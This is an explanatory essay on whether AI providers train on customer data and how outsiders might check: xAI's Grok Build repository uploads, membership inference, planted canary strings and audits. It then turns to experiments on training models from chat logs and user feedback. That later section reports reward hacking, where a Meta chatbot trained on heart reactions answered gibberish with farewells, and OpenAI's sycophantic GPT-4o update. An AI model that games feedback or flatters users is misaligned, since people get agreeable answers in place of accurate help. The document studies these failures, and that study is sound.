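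The exclusions have a similar effect. A hospital or bank with zero data retention can't join OpenAI's or Anthropic's program. xAI also excluded teams in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The shared data probably contains many prototypes and hobby projects, and little of the confidential professional work that would be hardest for a provider to find elsewhere.

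OpenAI also tells customers not to include sensitive, confidential or proprietary information in what they share. A consultancy that follows this advice might share its forecasts about elections and interest rates but keep back a question about a client's merger. The resulting training data would contain many questions about public matters, along with some private ones from careless customers who shared everything.

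The daily reset may lower the quality further. Unused tokens expire at midnight, so customers have a reason to run bulk jobs they wouldn't pay for, such as labeling thousands of old documents. Free access also brought WildChat a lot of automated traffic. A provider can filter out such traffic, but then the number of tokens it gives away is a poor guide to how much useful data it gets.

OpenAI doesn't publish how many organizations share their traffic, how much they send or how much of it goes into training. A thousand organizations using the full allowance would send about 4 trillion tokens a year, roughly two-thirds as many as the open model Olmo 3 was pretrained on. Actual use per organization is surely much lower, and much of the shared data must be news articles and other documents that OpenAI could get elsewhere, or answers that its own models wrote.

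The program has lasted two years, which suggests that OpenAI benefits from it, but the benefit could be customers as much as data. The forum user who was refused free tokens was paying for other companies' models and wanted to move most of that work to OpenAI. xAI has been even less open about where its data comes from. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores developers on disclosure, found in December 2025 that the company had published nothing about how it acquires data.

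## Can outsiders check a promise not to train on customer data?

A privacy promise about an AI product can mean that the provider doesn't receive customer data, doesn't store it, or doesn't train on it. Each claim needs separate proof. People can check what a program sends by monitoring their network traffic, but storage and training happen on the provider's machines. A researcher who investigated xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026 showed that it uploaded users' code and that xAI stored the code, but couldn't show whether xAI trained on it.

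### The Grok Build uploads

Grok Build runs on a programmer's computer and sends parts of the programmer's code to a Grok model. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) reports that the tool uploaded a whole code repository (a project folder with its history of changes) even when told not to read any files. The researcher, who publishes as cereblab, put a file with a unique marker in the repository, told the tool to reply "OK" without reading any files, and used a program that decrypted and recorded every request it sent. The captured upload contained the marker and the full history, and a second repository gave the same result. In a test on 12 GB of random files, the tool sent more than 5 GB to a storage address before the recording stopped, and only 192 KB to the model.

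This is about as firm as evidence that data was sent can be. The evidence that xAI stored the data was slightly less direct. Its server accepted the uploads, and the program named a Google Cloud storage bucket as their destination. xAI then promised to delete the data it had kept, which removed most of the doubt about storage. Cereblab acknowledged that it had no evidence on whether xAI used the data for training.

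The uploads continued after cereblab opted out of training by switching off xAI's "Improve the model" setting. That setting governs training, not whether code leaves the machine (The Hacker News, 2026), so the uploads don't show that xAI broke its promise about training. They would contradict a claim that code isn't sent, and The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code.

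The uploads stopped on July 13, although cereblab hadn't updated the tool. xAI had changed a setting on its servers, and CyberInsider notes that it could change the setting back at any time. The company said that it never stored code from customers with zero data retention, and that other users could turn off retention with a privacy command. In cereblab's test, the command affected what xAI kept but not what the tool sent.

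Elon Musk said keeping some data helps with debugging, and promised that everything users had uploaded would be "completely and utterly deleted". Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, replies that a project's history and passwords are no use for debugging, though the history could help train a model. This suggests a possible motive, but it isn't evidence of training.

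SpaceXAI released Grok Build's source code on July 15. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that it had turned off default retention for all users and was deleting the coding data it had retained. Willison found remnants of the upload code, apparently disabled. Anyone can now inspect what the published program sends from a user's computer, but can't learn from its code what happened to repositories already uploaded. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* lists as an open question how customers could verify the deletion.

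Even a test of what software sends can give a wrong result. cereblab first concluded that the large uploads were failing, because a monitoring tool had watched one process and missed the one doing the uploading. The method also works only for software on the tester's own computer. Someone using a forecasting assistant in a browser can see what goes to the product maker, but not what the product maker's server passes on. The provider has to receive each question anyway, so these users depend on the promises about storage and training.

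### Guessing from a model's behavior

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tried it on classifiers they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data can itself reveal something private.

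The usual evidence that a language model was trained on a text is the probability it gives to each token, since training on a text tends to raise those probabilities. An analyst who suspects that a provider trained on her memo could average the log-probabilities over the whole memo and check whether the result is suspiciously high, but the average depends mostly on how predictable the memo is. A routine paragraph about interest rates will have a high average even in a model that was never trained on it.

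A customer who wants to check whether a model was trained on her memo needs a comparison, ideally with many models trained the same way on the same data without the memo. The share of those models that score the memo at least as high as the provider's model does is the false-positive rate, the chance of accusing an innocent provider. But she doesn't know what else was in the training data, and she can't afford to train even one large model.

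Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this problem rules out membership inference as proof, however good the attacks get. Researchers often measure false positives on other texts that the model can't have seen instead, such as articles written after its training ended. But newer articles differ from older ones in topic and vocabulary, and Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, show how badly this can mislead. They measured an attack by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A well-known attack scored about 0.7 when the Wikipedia articles in the training data were older than those outside it, and about 0.5 when both came from the same period. Maini and colleagues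 then replaced the old training articles with other old articles that the model had *not* trained on. The attack still scored 0.7, so it was detecting the articles' age.

Matching the texts more carefully doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose half of all models that never saw the memo would give it a high score by chance, but none would give the comparison texts a high score. A test on those texts would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for the memo is 50%. The tester has only one model and can't tell whether it gave the memo a high score by chance.

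Another substitute is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. In their hypothetical example, J.K. Rowling picks the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan pages, but never on the books, would still rate "Harry Potter" as more likely than the names she rejected. This objection applies much less to private logs, because few people quote a confidential memo online. Comparable texts are still hard to find, however.

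### Testing many texts together

Maini and colleagues proposed *dataset inference*, which combines weak signals from many texts in a collection. The owner supplies suspect texts and similar ones that the provider can't have had. The tester takes half of each set and runs several membership attacks, which estimate whether a model was trained on a given text, then fits a simple model to learn which attacks separate the two sets. The tester applies that simple model to the other halves and checks whether the suspect texts score as significantly more likely to be training data. In experiments on open models, about 1,000 texts were enough to detect training on every part of the Pile, a large dataset, with no false alarms.

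The comparison set is again the weak point. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found differences between the training texts and the held-out texts even when both were blog posts by the same author. It proposes using a language model to generate the comparison texts instead.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested the original method, the version with synthetic texts and a third method on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. On four parts of the Pile, with a matched comparison set, the original method was right in 28 of 32 cases. The version with synthetic texts was right in 12, partly because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator. When the comparison set didn't match, the original method could indicate training that had never happened.

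Tests of whether a single text was used in training are also still weak. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper trained many comparison models to run one of the strongest known attacks, but still got AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). Shi, Xiang and colleagues ran 18 attacks on the open OLMo 2 models, whose later training included WildChat conversations, and the best attack had an average AUC of 0.68 (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Making the comparison texts less similar changed the scores by up to 0.42.

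The cleanest experiment comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training with a 1-billion-parameter model. Into the training data they inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin flip. The official model had trained on the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, so it served as the comparison model that an outsider lacks.

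Training on a document once slightly raised the probability the model assigned to it, on average. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the basic test caught only 3.8% of the documents inserted into the training data. If a provider had trained on 1 in 500 of the suspected documents, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. Combining evidence from multiple documents greatly improved detection, as long as the comparison model was similar to the model being tested.

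| What the tester can compare the model with | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 to 0.57 | Not estimated |
| A version from before this stage of training | 0.60 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The exact twin without the documents | 0.77 | 13 |

(The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.)

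A customer of a commercial provider is normally in the situation in the top row, or at best in something like the second row if the provider still offers an older model. Short texts were easier to detect than long ones. With a threshold set for each kind of document, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Chat logs may be more like the posts, but the test needed the exact twin to reach 52%.

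The experiment also shows how a bad comparison can produce a false accusation. Training on the new scientific papers made the model better at scientific papers in general. This improvement on papers it had never seen was larger than the extra improvement on the inserted papers from being included in training. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test gave a false positive more than 99.9% of the time. A forecasting company could likewise wrongly accuse a provider of training on its data if the provider had bought forecasting data from someone else.

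### Planting a random string

A tester who plants something chosen at random doesn't need the comparison model. Zhang and colleagues explain why, and their reasoning applies to a forecasting product.

1. The product maker generates 1,000 random strings, such as "file reference 731-208-445", and stores the list with a dated record so that it can't change the list later.
2. It picks one string at random, puts it in its API traffic and keeps all 1,000 away from every other route into training.
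3. When the provider releases a new model, the product maker measures how probable the model finds each string in the same context and ranks them.
4. If the planted string ranks first, the product maker has evidence that the provider trained on it.

If the provider didn't train on the traffic, its model can't depend on which string the product maker picked. The model may well rank some strings above others, perhaps because of the digits they contain, but only one of the 1,000 can rank first, and the chance that it is the planted one is 1 in 1,000. More generally, the chance that the planted string ranks in the top *k* of *N* strings is at most *k*/*N*. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the provider's data or training method.

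The 1 in 1,000 is the chance of a false alarm in one test, not the chance that the provider is innocent. If 1,000 customers each tested an honest provider, about one would get a positive result. A customer who tests ten successive models has up to a 1% chance of at least one false alarm. She can reduce this risk by planting a second string from a separate list, because both strings would rank first by luck in only one in a million tests of a single model.

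A positive result also doesn't show how the string reached the training data. The product maker's logging service may have leaked it, or an employee may have switched on data sharing by mistake. An employee could also have pasted the string into a personal ChatGPT account that allows training. The product maker can narrow down the source by planting a different string in each channel.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. An owner can watermark text by using a secret key to favor certain words, then check whether the model has learned the same pattern. She can also get the model to reproduce a long, unusual passage from a short prompt. If a model completed a page of the analyst's confidential memo word for word, no statistical test would be necessary. But models rarely memorize a text that well unless it appeared many times in training.

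### Why a negative result proves little

If the planted string ranks 412th, the provider may have kept its promise, or it may have trained on the traffic in a way the test did not detect.

The provider may have filtered out the string. Developers remove duplicates, personal details and text that looks like gibberish, and a random reference number could fall into any of these categories. It could then train on the rest of the memo.

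The model may also have seen the string only once. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the share of scientific papers that the test detected rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, with the exact twin for comparison. The higher figures each come from only about 100 pairs. Later training also weakened the effect, and documents inserted near the start kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. A product maker can repeat its string in hundreds of requests, but the provider's software is then more likely to remove the copies.

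The tester may not have access to the model's probabilities. Some APIs return them, but often only for the few most likely tokens at each step of the model's own answer, which makes it hard to score 1,000 strings of the tester's choosing. Without probabilities, the tester has to sample many answers and count how often each string appears. If the strings are nine-digit numbers, the count could easily be zero for all 1,000.

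Finally, the provider may have used the traffic only as a reward. Reinforcement learning from a thumbs-up can shape a model's answers without teaching it to repeat the text of the conversation. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) tested at Google whether this kind of training can be detected in small open models. They put random strings in documents and trained some models with the documents and others without them. Using the strings to tell the two groups apart gave an AUC of 0.54, which is close to guessing.

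Researchers got better results by planting a behavior. They put a rare marker in some documents and gave better ratings to answers that responded to the marker with an odd stylistic habit, such as a particular row of emojis. Then they checked whether the marker made the trained model more likely to show the habit. This test detected 67% of the models trained on the documents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

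That is progress, but a 10% false-positive rate is far too high to support an accusation. Chen and colleagues also set their threshold using models they knew had followed the rules, and an outsider wouldn't have such models. A tester might get around this by drawing the marker at random from a long list and ranking the candidates, as with planted strings.

Planting enough examples is also difficult. Planted examples made up 1% of the training data, and the signal disappeared below 0.1%. Chen and colleagues estimate that an auditor would need hundreds or perhaps a thousand interactions to reach 1%, based on published training sets of about 31,000 and 144,000 examples. If a provider trained on millions of conversations, the auditor would need tens of thousands of interactions, and all of them would have to pass the provider's filters.

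### Proof that needs the provider's help

A provider could offer much better evidence than outsiders can collect. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed one method, called proof of training data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and keeps a record of the data, its order and the code. It commits to this record early by handing over cryptographic fingerprints, which would no longer match if it altered the record later. A verifier then reruns selected stretches of training from one saved copy to the next and checks that the results agree apart from small numerical differences.

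Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier also uses a check that needs less. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen, so each saved copy should do unusually well on the data that the developer says came just before it. Results from Banaei and colleagues, who tracked documents through 24 saved copies, support this idea. Each document's effect was close to zero until it was inserted, then jumped and faded.

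The method is better at confirming that the listed data went in than at ruling out a small amount of unlisted data. A few thousand customer conversations might change the model too little for the less compute-intensive check to detect, and the verifier might not rerun the part of training that used them. The verifier also needs access to the model's weights and training data, which providers guard closely. Even an accurate record could fail to reveal indirect use of customer data. If a provider used customers' forecasts to write synthetic practice questions, the training data would contain the questions but not the forecasts.

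*Confidential computing* addresses storage instead. A special processor encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The processor also produces a signed statement of which software it is running, and the customer's device sends data only if outsiders have been able to inspect that version of the software. If that software keeps no copy of the data and sends none elsewhere, the provider has no copy to train on later. Apple uses a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests too demanding for its phones.

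Confidential computing would make cheating harder and riskier for a provider, but not impossible. Someone still has to read the software closely enough to establish that it keeps no copies of customer data. The company or cloud operator that the customer wants to check also controls the hardware. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a person with physical access could extract secret keys from leading confidential-computing processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Confidential computing also conflicts with abuse monitoring that relies on stored prompts, unless the monitoring can run inside the protected system.

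An outside audit could answer the question more directly. An auditor could follow customer data from the API logs through the company's systems, see who has permission to copy it, interview the staff who assemble training sets and search those sets for planted strings. A text search would find a string that occurred only once, which the statistical tests would probably miss. Zarzecki and colleagues similarly conclude that records of where data came from are better evidence than statistical detection.

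SOC 2 reports, the security audits that providers commonly advertise, usually don't verify a promise not to train on customer data. An accounting firm checks whether certain controls worked over a period of months, and the company largely decides which systems and commitments the report covers. A customer who wants assurance about training can ask whether the auditor examined the training data or only the rules for access to it. Even a thorough audit relies on the company to show the auditor all its data.

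### Regulators and courts

Regulators and courts can demand records that no customer could get. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking their own privacy promises. Its 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, involved something close to spillover. The company had told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most users. Everalbum also used faces from their photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. The settlement required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, as well as photos it had kept from closed accounts.

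The commission got a similar order in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. In January 2024 it warned companies that sell access to AI models that they could face the same remedy if they secretly trained on customers' data. Deletion would be a severe penalty for a large provider, which could lose a model that was very expensive to train, so a regulator might hesitate to demand it over a small amount of data. Both orders concerned much smaller and more specialized systems than today's general models.

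Regulators don't always look at the data themselves. The Canadian findings about ChatGPT, for example, rest largely on OpenAI's own account. Lawsuits can go further through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched OpenAI's training data on machines the company had set up, so they could look for articles directly instead of inferring their presence from the model's behavior. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers complained that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the search results, though they didn't accuse the company of doing so deliberately.

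The same case shows that a court can override a promise to delete. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) criticizes a May 2025 order that made OpenAI preserve user data regardless of what its users had chosen. The order covered deleted conversations but exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Users therefore can't treat a deletion period as a guarantee, although preserving data for a lawsuit isn't the same as training on it.

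A customer who wants discovery must first persuade a court that the complaint is plausible, and a general suspicion that AI companies train on everything is unlikely to be enough. An employee's testimony or an internal document would help most. A planted string that ranked first out of 1,000 candidates could also help, especially if the product maker had given the list of candidates to a lawyer beforehand and a second planted string produced the same result.

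## How much do chat logs and user feedback improve a model?

In published experiments, training on feedback makes people like a model's answers more. Its effect on general ability is smaller and less consistent, and other parts of the training often produce most of the gain.

### Learning from a follow-up message

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, tested two methods at Meta. They first had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In another 27%, the user tried again with some feedback, such as a requirement that the answer had missed. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

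Suppose an analyst asks a research assistant whether a central bank is likely to cut interest rates before March. The assistant replies with four paragraphs on the state of the economy. She writes back that she wants a probability and a base rate, meaning how often the bank has cut rates in similar conditions. The first method, user-guided rewrites, turns this exchange into training data in five steps:

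1. A language model labels her second message as a new attempt with feedback.
2. The model in training reads its own four paragraphs and her complaint, then rewrites the answer. The new version opens with "35%" and a base rate.
3. A reward model scores both versions. If the rewrite scores lower, the developers discard the pair.
4. A language model condenses the analyst's past conversations into a "persona", a short description such as "wants numbers and brief answers".
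5. Direct preference optimization trains the model to favor the rewrite over the original, given her first question and the persona. Her complaint is absent at this point, so the model has to learn to give the number the first time.

The second method, user-based rewards, works even if she never complains. The model writes 64 answers to her first question, a reward model scores them using her persona, and training teaches the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

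Jin and colleagues applied both methods to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a control for each. For the rewrites, the control model answered the question again without the complaint. For the rewards, the reward model scored answers without the persona.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
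| Rewrites without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Rewards with the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

For the first column of results, OpenAI's o3 model read the earlier conversations of 100 WildChat users and judged which answer each user would prefer. The other two columns show results from public tests on general requests, also judged by a language model.

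The feedback added 5.7 points on the test that imitates particular users, but only 0.5 and 1.2 points on the public tests. The persona added 3.4 points on the first test and almost nothing on the others. Most of the improvement came from training that needs only users' questions and a reward model. Those questions also came from the logs, so the controls measure the value of users' reactions, not the logs as a whole.

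The feedback also didn't quite match the answers it was paired with. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, so the users' complaints referred to text that was no longer in the data. Feedback on the model's own answers might work better.

The same experiments also showed a clear gain in ability, with average accuracy on four reasoning tests rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. But this feedback came from simulated users. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to math problems from a dataset in which people had already marked the faulty steps, then generated messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Few real users could locate errors that reliably. The result is good evidence that accurate feedback teaches reasoning, but we can learn little from it about how much accurate feedback chat logs contain.

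When Jin and colleagues left out the reward-model filter, the gains from rewrites shrank by more than four-fifths, to 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the public ones. Conversations from 1,268 users also improved the model more than an equal amount of data from 10 users. *WildReward* reports the same pattern for reward models. This is a problem for a small product that hopes its logs will be valuable, because a few dozen loyal analysts may produce a lot of text without much variety.

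### Mixed results from the same logs

Researchers tried to train models on users' reactions well before ChatGPT. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trace the idea to a 2019 chatbot that learned from how its conversation partners responded. Later projects estimated users' satisfaction from the length of their replies, or trained models on users' edits to their text. In 2024, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend used a language model to find feedback in chat logs, then trained models toward answers users had praised and away from those they had criticized.

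Liu and colleagues found that this last approach could make a model worse. It lowered one small model's score on WildBench, a test built from long, difficult requests by real users, from 26.0 to between 21 and 25, depending on the logs. They then asked whether a model would learn more from the content of a complaint than from the fact that someone had complained.

Liu and colleagues used WildChat and LMSYS, a set of logs from a website where people compare anonymous models. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to each question that had drawn a complaint, either from scratch or using the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 20,000 conversations and scored them on WildBench and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 shorter questions written for testing.

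| Logs and model | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |

Using complaints improved MT-Bench scores in three of four cases and lowered WildBench scores in all four. Using complaints to choose the questions didn't help on WildBench either, where models did best when Liu and colleagues picked conversations at random.

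One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants. A model trained to anticipate unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. After learning from the analyst's complaint, for example, it might give a probability to someone who had asked for a summary of the arguments.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who developed the 2024 method, published a reply in September 2026. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues that the feedback is useful and the judges miss it. The researchers had a model insert errors into good answers, such as swapping cause and effect in a sentence about inflation and interest rates, then asked other models to improve the answers with and without feedback. The small model Qwen3-8B fixed 78% of the errors with feedback and 43% without. On 1,000 real conversations, it addressed the user's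 complaint 53% of the time with feedback and 26% without. For the larger Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 89% and 70%.

They then took the real conversations in which only the version with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a judge model to choose between the two versions. The judge chose correctly in 54% of cases for the small model and 34% for the large one. If judges are this unreliable, some of the losses that Liu and colleagues measured may not be real.

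The reply doesn't settle the question, because its evidence from real conversations is weaker than its evidence from planted errors. The model that judged whether a complaint had been addressed could read the complaint, and it agreed with human annotators only slightly more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). A filter had removed more than half of the feedback as personal preference, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared revised answers rather than trained models, and fixing an answer with the complaint in view is easier than learning from the complaint to answer the next person better.

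Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train models, using a method that needs no reward model. The model calculates how likely each token of its old answer was, first without and then with the user's next message in view. The training signal for a token is

ln [ P(token, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token, given the conversation) ].

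Suppose the assistant opened its four paragraphs with "Several", and the model's probability for that word falls from 0.4 to 0.1 when the analyst's complaint is added to its context. The signal is ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, so training makes the model less likely to open with that word. If her next message is about something else, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing from it.

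Qwen3-8B improved on all five main tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points, when trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. When it was trained on 14,000 random conversations, its scores changed by between -0.6 and +1.4 points. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard math and coding requests.

Imitating the logs worked much worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on the logged answers, which older and weaker models had written, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 58.1 to 51.2. A provider's old answers presumably become less useful to imitate each time its models improve, while users' questions and complaints may stay useful for longer.

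User reactions seem to carry some information about correctness. *WildReward* describes a reward model trained on 186,000 of them. The hardest part of one benchmark tests whether a model chooses the correct answer over a better-looking one. The model was right 69.7% of the time on that part, against 62.8% for the best conventional reward model tested. On another benchmark, it trailed the best model by nine points.

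### Training on "Love" reactions

Meta has also tested training on feedback with live users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict when users would attach a heart emoji to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot, which users do for about one answer in a thousand. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Then they randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

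| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on experts' comparisons, so it doesn't show that live users got less help. Safety scores also fell somewhat.

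The trained models were more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. In a clear case of reward hacking, the most heavily trained version sometimes answered gibberish with a string of farewells.

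The reward model was very good at predicting what users would like. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same company, is the closest thing to a replication. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, the company ran week-long live tests of eight versions, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

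In one comparison, they trained the same starting model twice, once on prompts from users of the latest version and once on prompts from users of older versions. Training on the newer prompts led to 10.6% more use per active user. That result measures only engagement, but it suggests that a provider with a steady supply of current conversations has an advantage over one with a large archive.

Users' reactions played a fairly small part in this success. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers to prompts, many of them from real users. Nie and colleagues decided that models of users' thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct reward for RL, and used them only to help rank candidate answers for fine-tuning. They had seen the effects of too much optimization when their reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but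 people in the live test used it 2.9% less.

The project also weakened the model's general ability. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a hard math test and 66.6% on a coding test, while the general Llama model scored 68.0% and 86.0%. That version came before the public launch, so large-scale user data can't explain the loss. Training for engaging conversation may well have caused it.

### Why feedback misleads

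Most users give no feedback. In a nine-week study of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Written reactions are more common but often don't indicate quality. In a sample of 10,000 WildChat follow-ups, *WildReward* classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

The people who do respond tend to be delighted or annoyed, so they aren't typical users. Suppose a product gives 10,000 answers and 8,000 are good. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the product maker collects 80 positive and 200 negative ratings. The approval rate is then 29%, even though 80% of the answers were good.

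Gaps of this size may occur in practice. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. The correction depends on assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. In the paper's simulations, it was off by 4 to 13 percentage points when the operator had a rough idea of those rates, and by 22 to 33 points otherwise.

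The bias also varies by subject. Nie and colleagues found very different ratios of positive to negative ratings for romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings well from the topic alone. People also reward the final answer but rarely the clarifying question that came before it, which teaches a model to stop asking. That would hurt a research assistant, since one good question at the start can save an afternoon of work on the wrong problem.

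Even clear feedback can teach a model the wrong behavior. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for going along with requests it should have refused. Users also criticize proper refusals. *WildReward*'s pipeline corrected only 572 cases of this kind, about 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, the reward model's accuracy on questions where refusal was the right answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

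### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several of these problems appeared in the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which was released in a product with 500 million weekly users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on May 2, it said that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal it had added was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone.

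Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off. However, the automated tests looked good, none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began withdrawing the update.

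The small live test failed for a reason that also applies to Meta's experiments. OpenAI's live tests count ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on them whether or not its answers have improved. Han and colleagues similarly trained on hearts and then used hearts to measure the result. They found the drop in helpfulness because they scored helpfulness separately.

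OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the live tests look good.

### Satisfaction or ability?

The live experiments found real gains in satisfaction and engagement. Tests with a language model as judge are harder to interpret, because the judge may give an answer a high score for being correct or for the same polish that wins over human readers. The dispute between Liu and Don-Yehiya shows how much conclusions can depend on which of these the judge is scoring.

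Tests with fixed right answers give the clearest evidence of ability, and training on real conversations raises scores on them only slightly. Kleine Buening and colleagues' best model improved by 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.1 points on a test of following checkable instructions. *WildReward* also reports better mathematical reasoning after training with its reward model. Agents would benefit much more from improvements like these than from a warmer tone.

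All these ability results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it's unclear how well they apply to the largest models. Kleine Buening and colleagues found their method worked best when the model could interpret what users meant, which should favor stronger models. But in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, the stronger model gained less from feedback because it could fix more problems unaided. A big provider would also have enough conversations to keep only the most informative ones.

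### When users can't tell whether an answer is good

The model learned from the analyst's complaint to give a probability, but the complaint didn't show whether 35% was the right one. She might give the forecast a thumbs-up in January because the reasoning seems sensible, then find out in March that it was badly wrong.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated what happens when a model learns from users in this position. Very small models worked through 30 tasks a day, and each night a training program fine-tuned them on the attempts a judge had accepted. In an online shopping task, the simulated customers knew whether they had received the right product. In a customer-service task, they saw only the conversation, so they couldn't check whether the agent had changed the records correctly.

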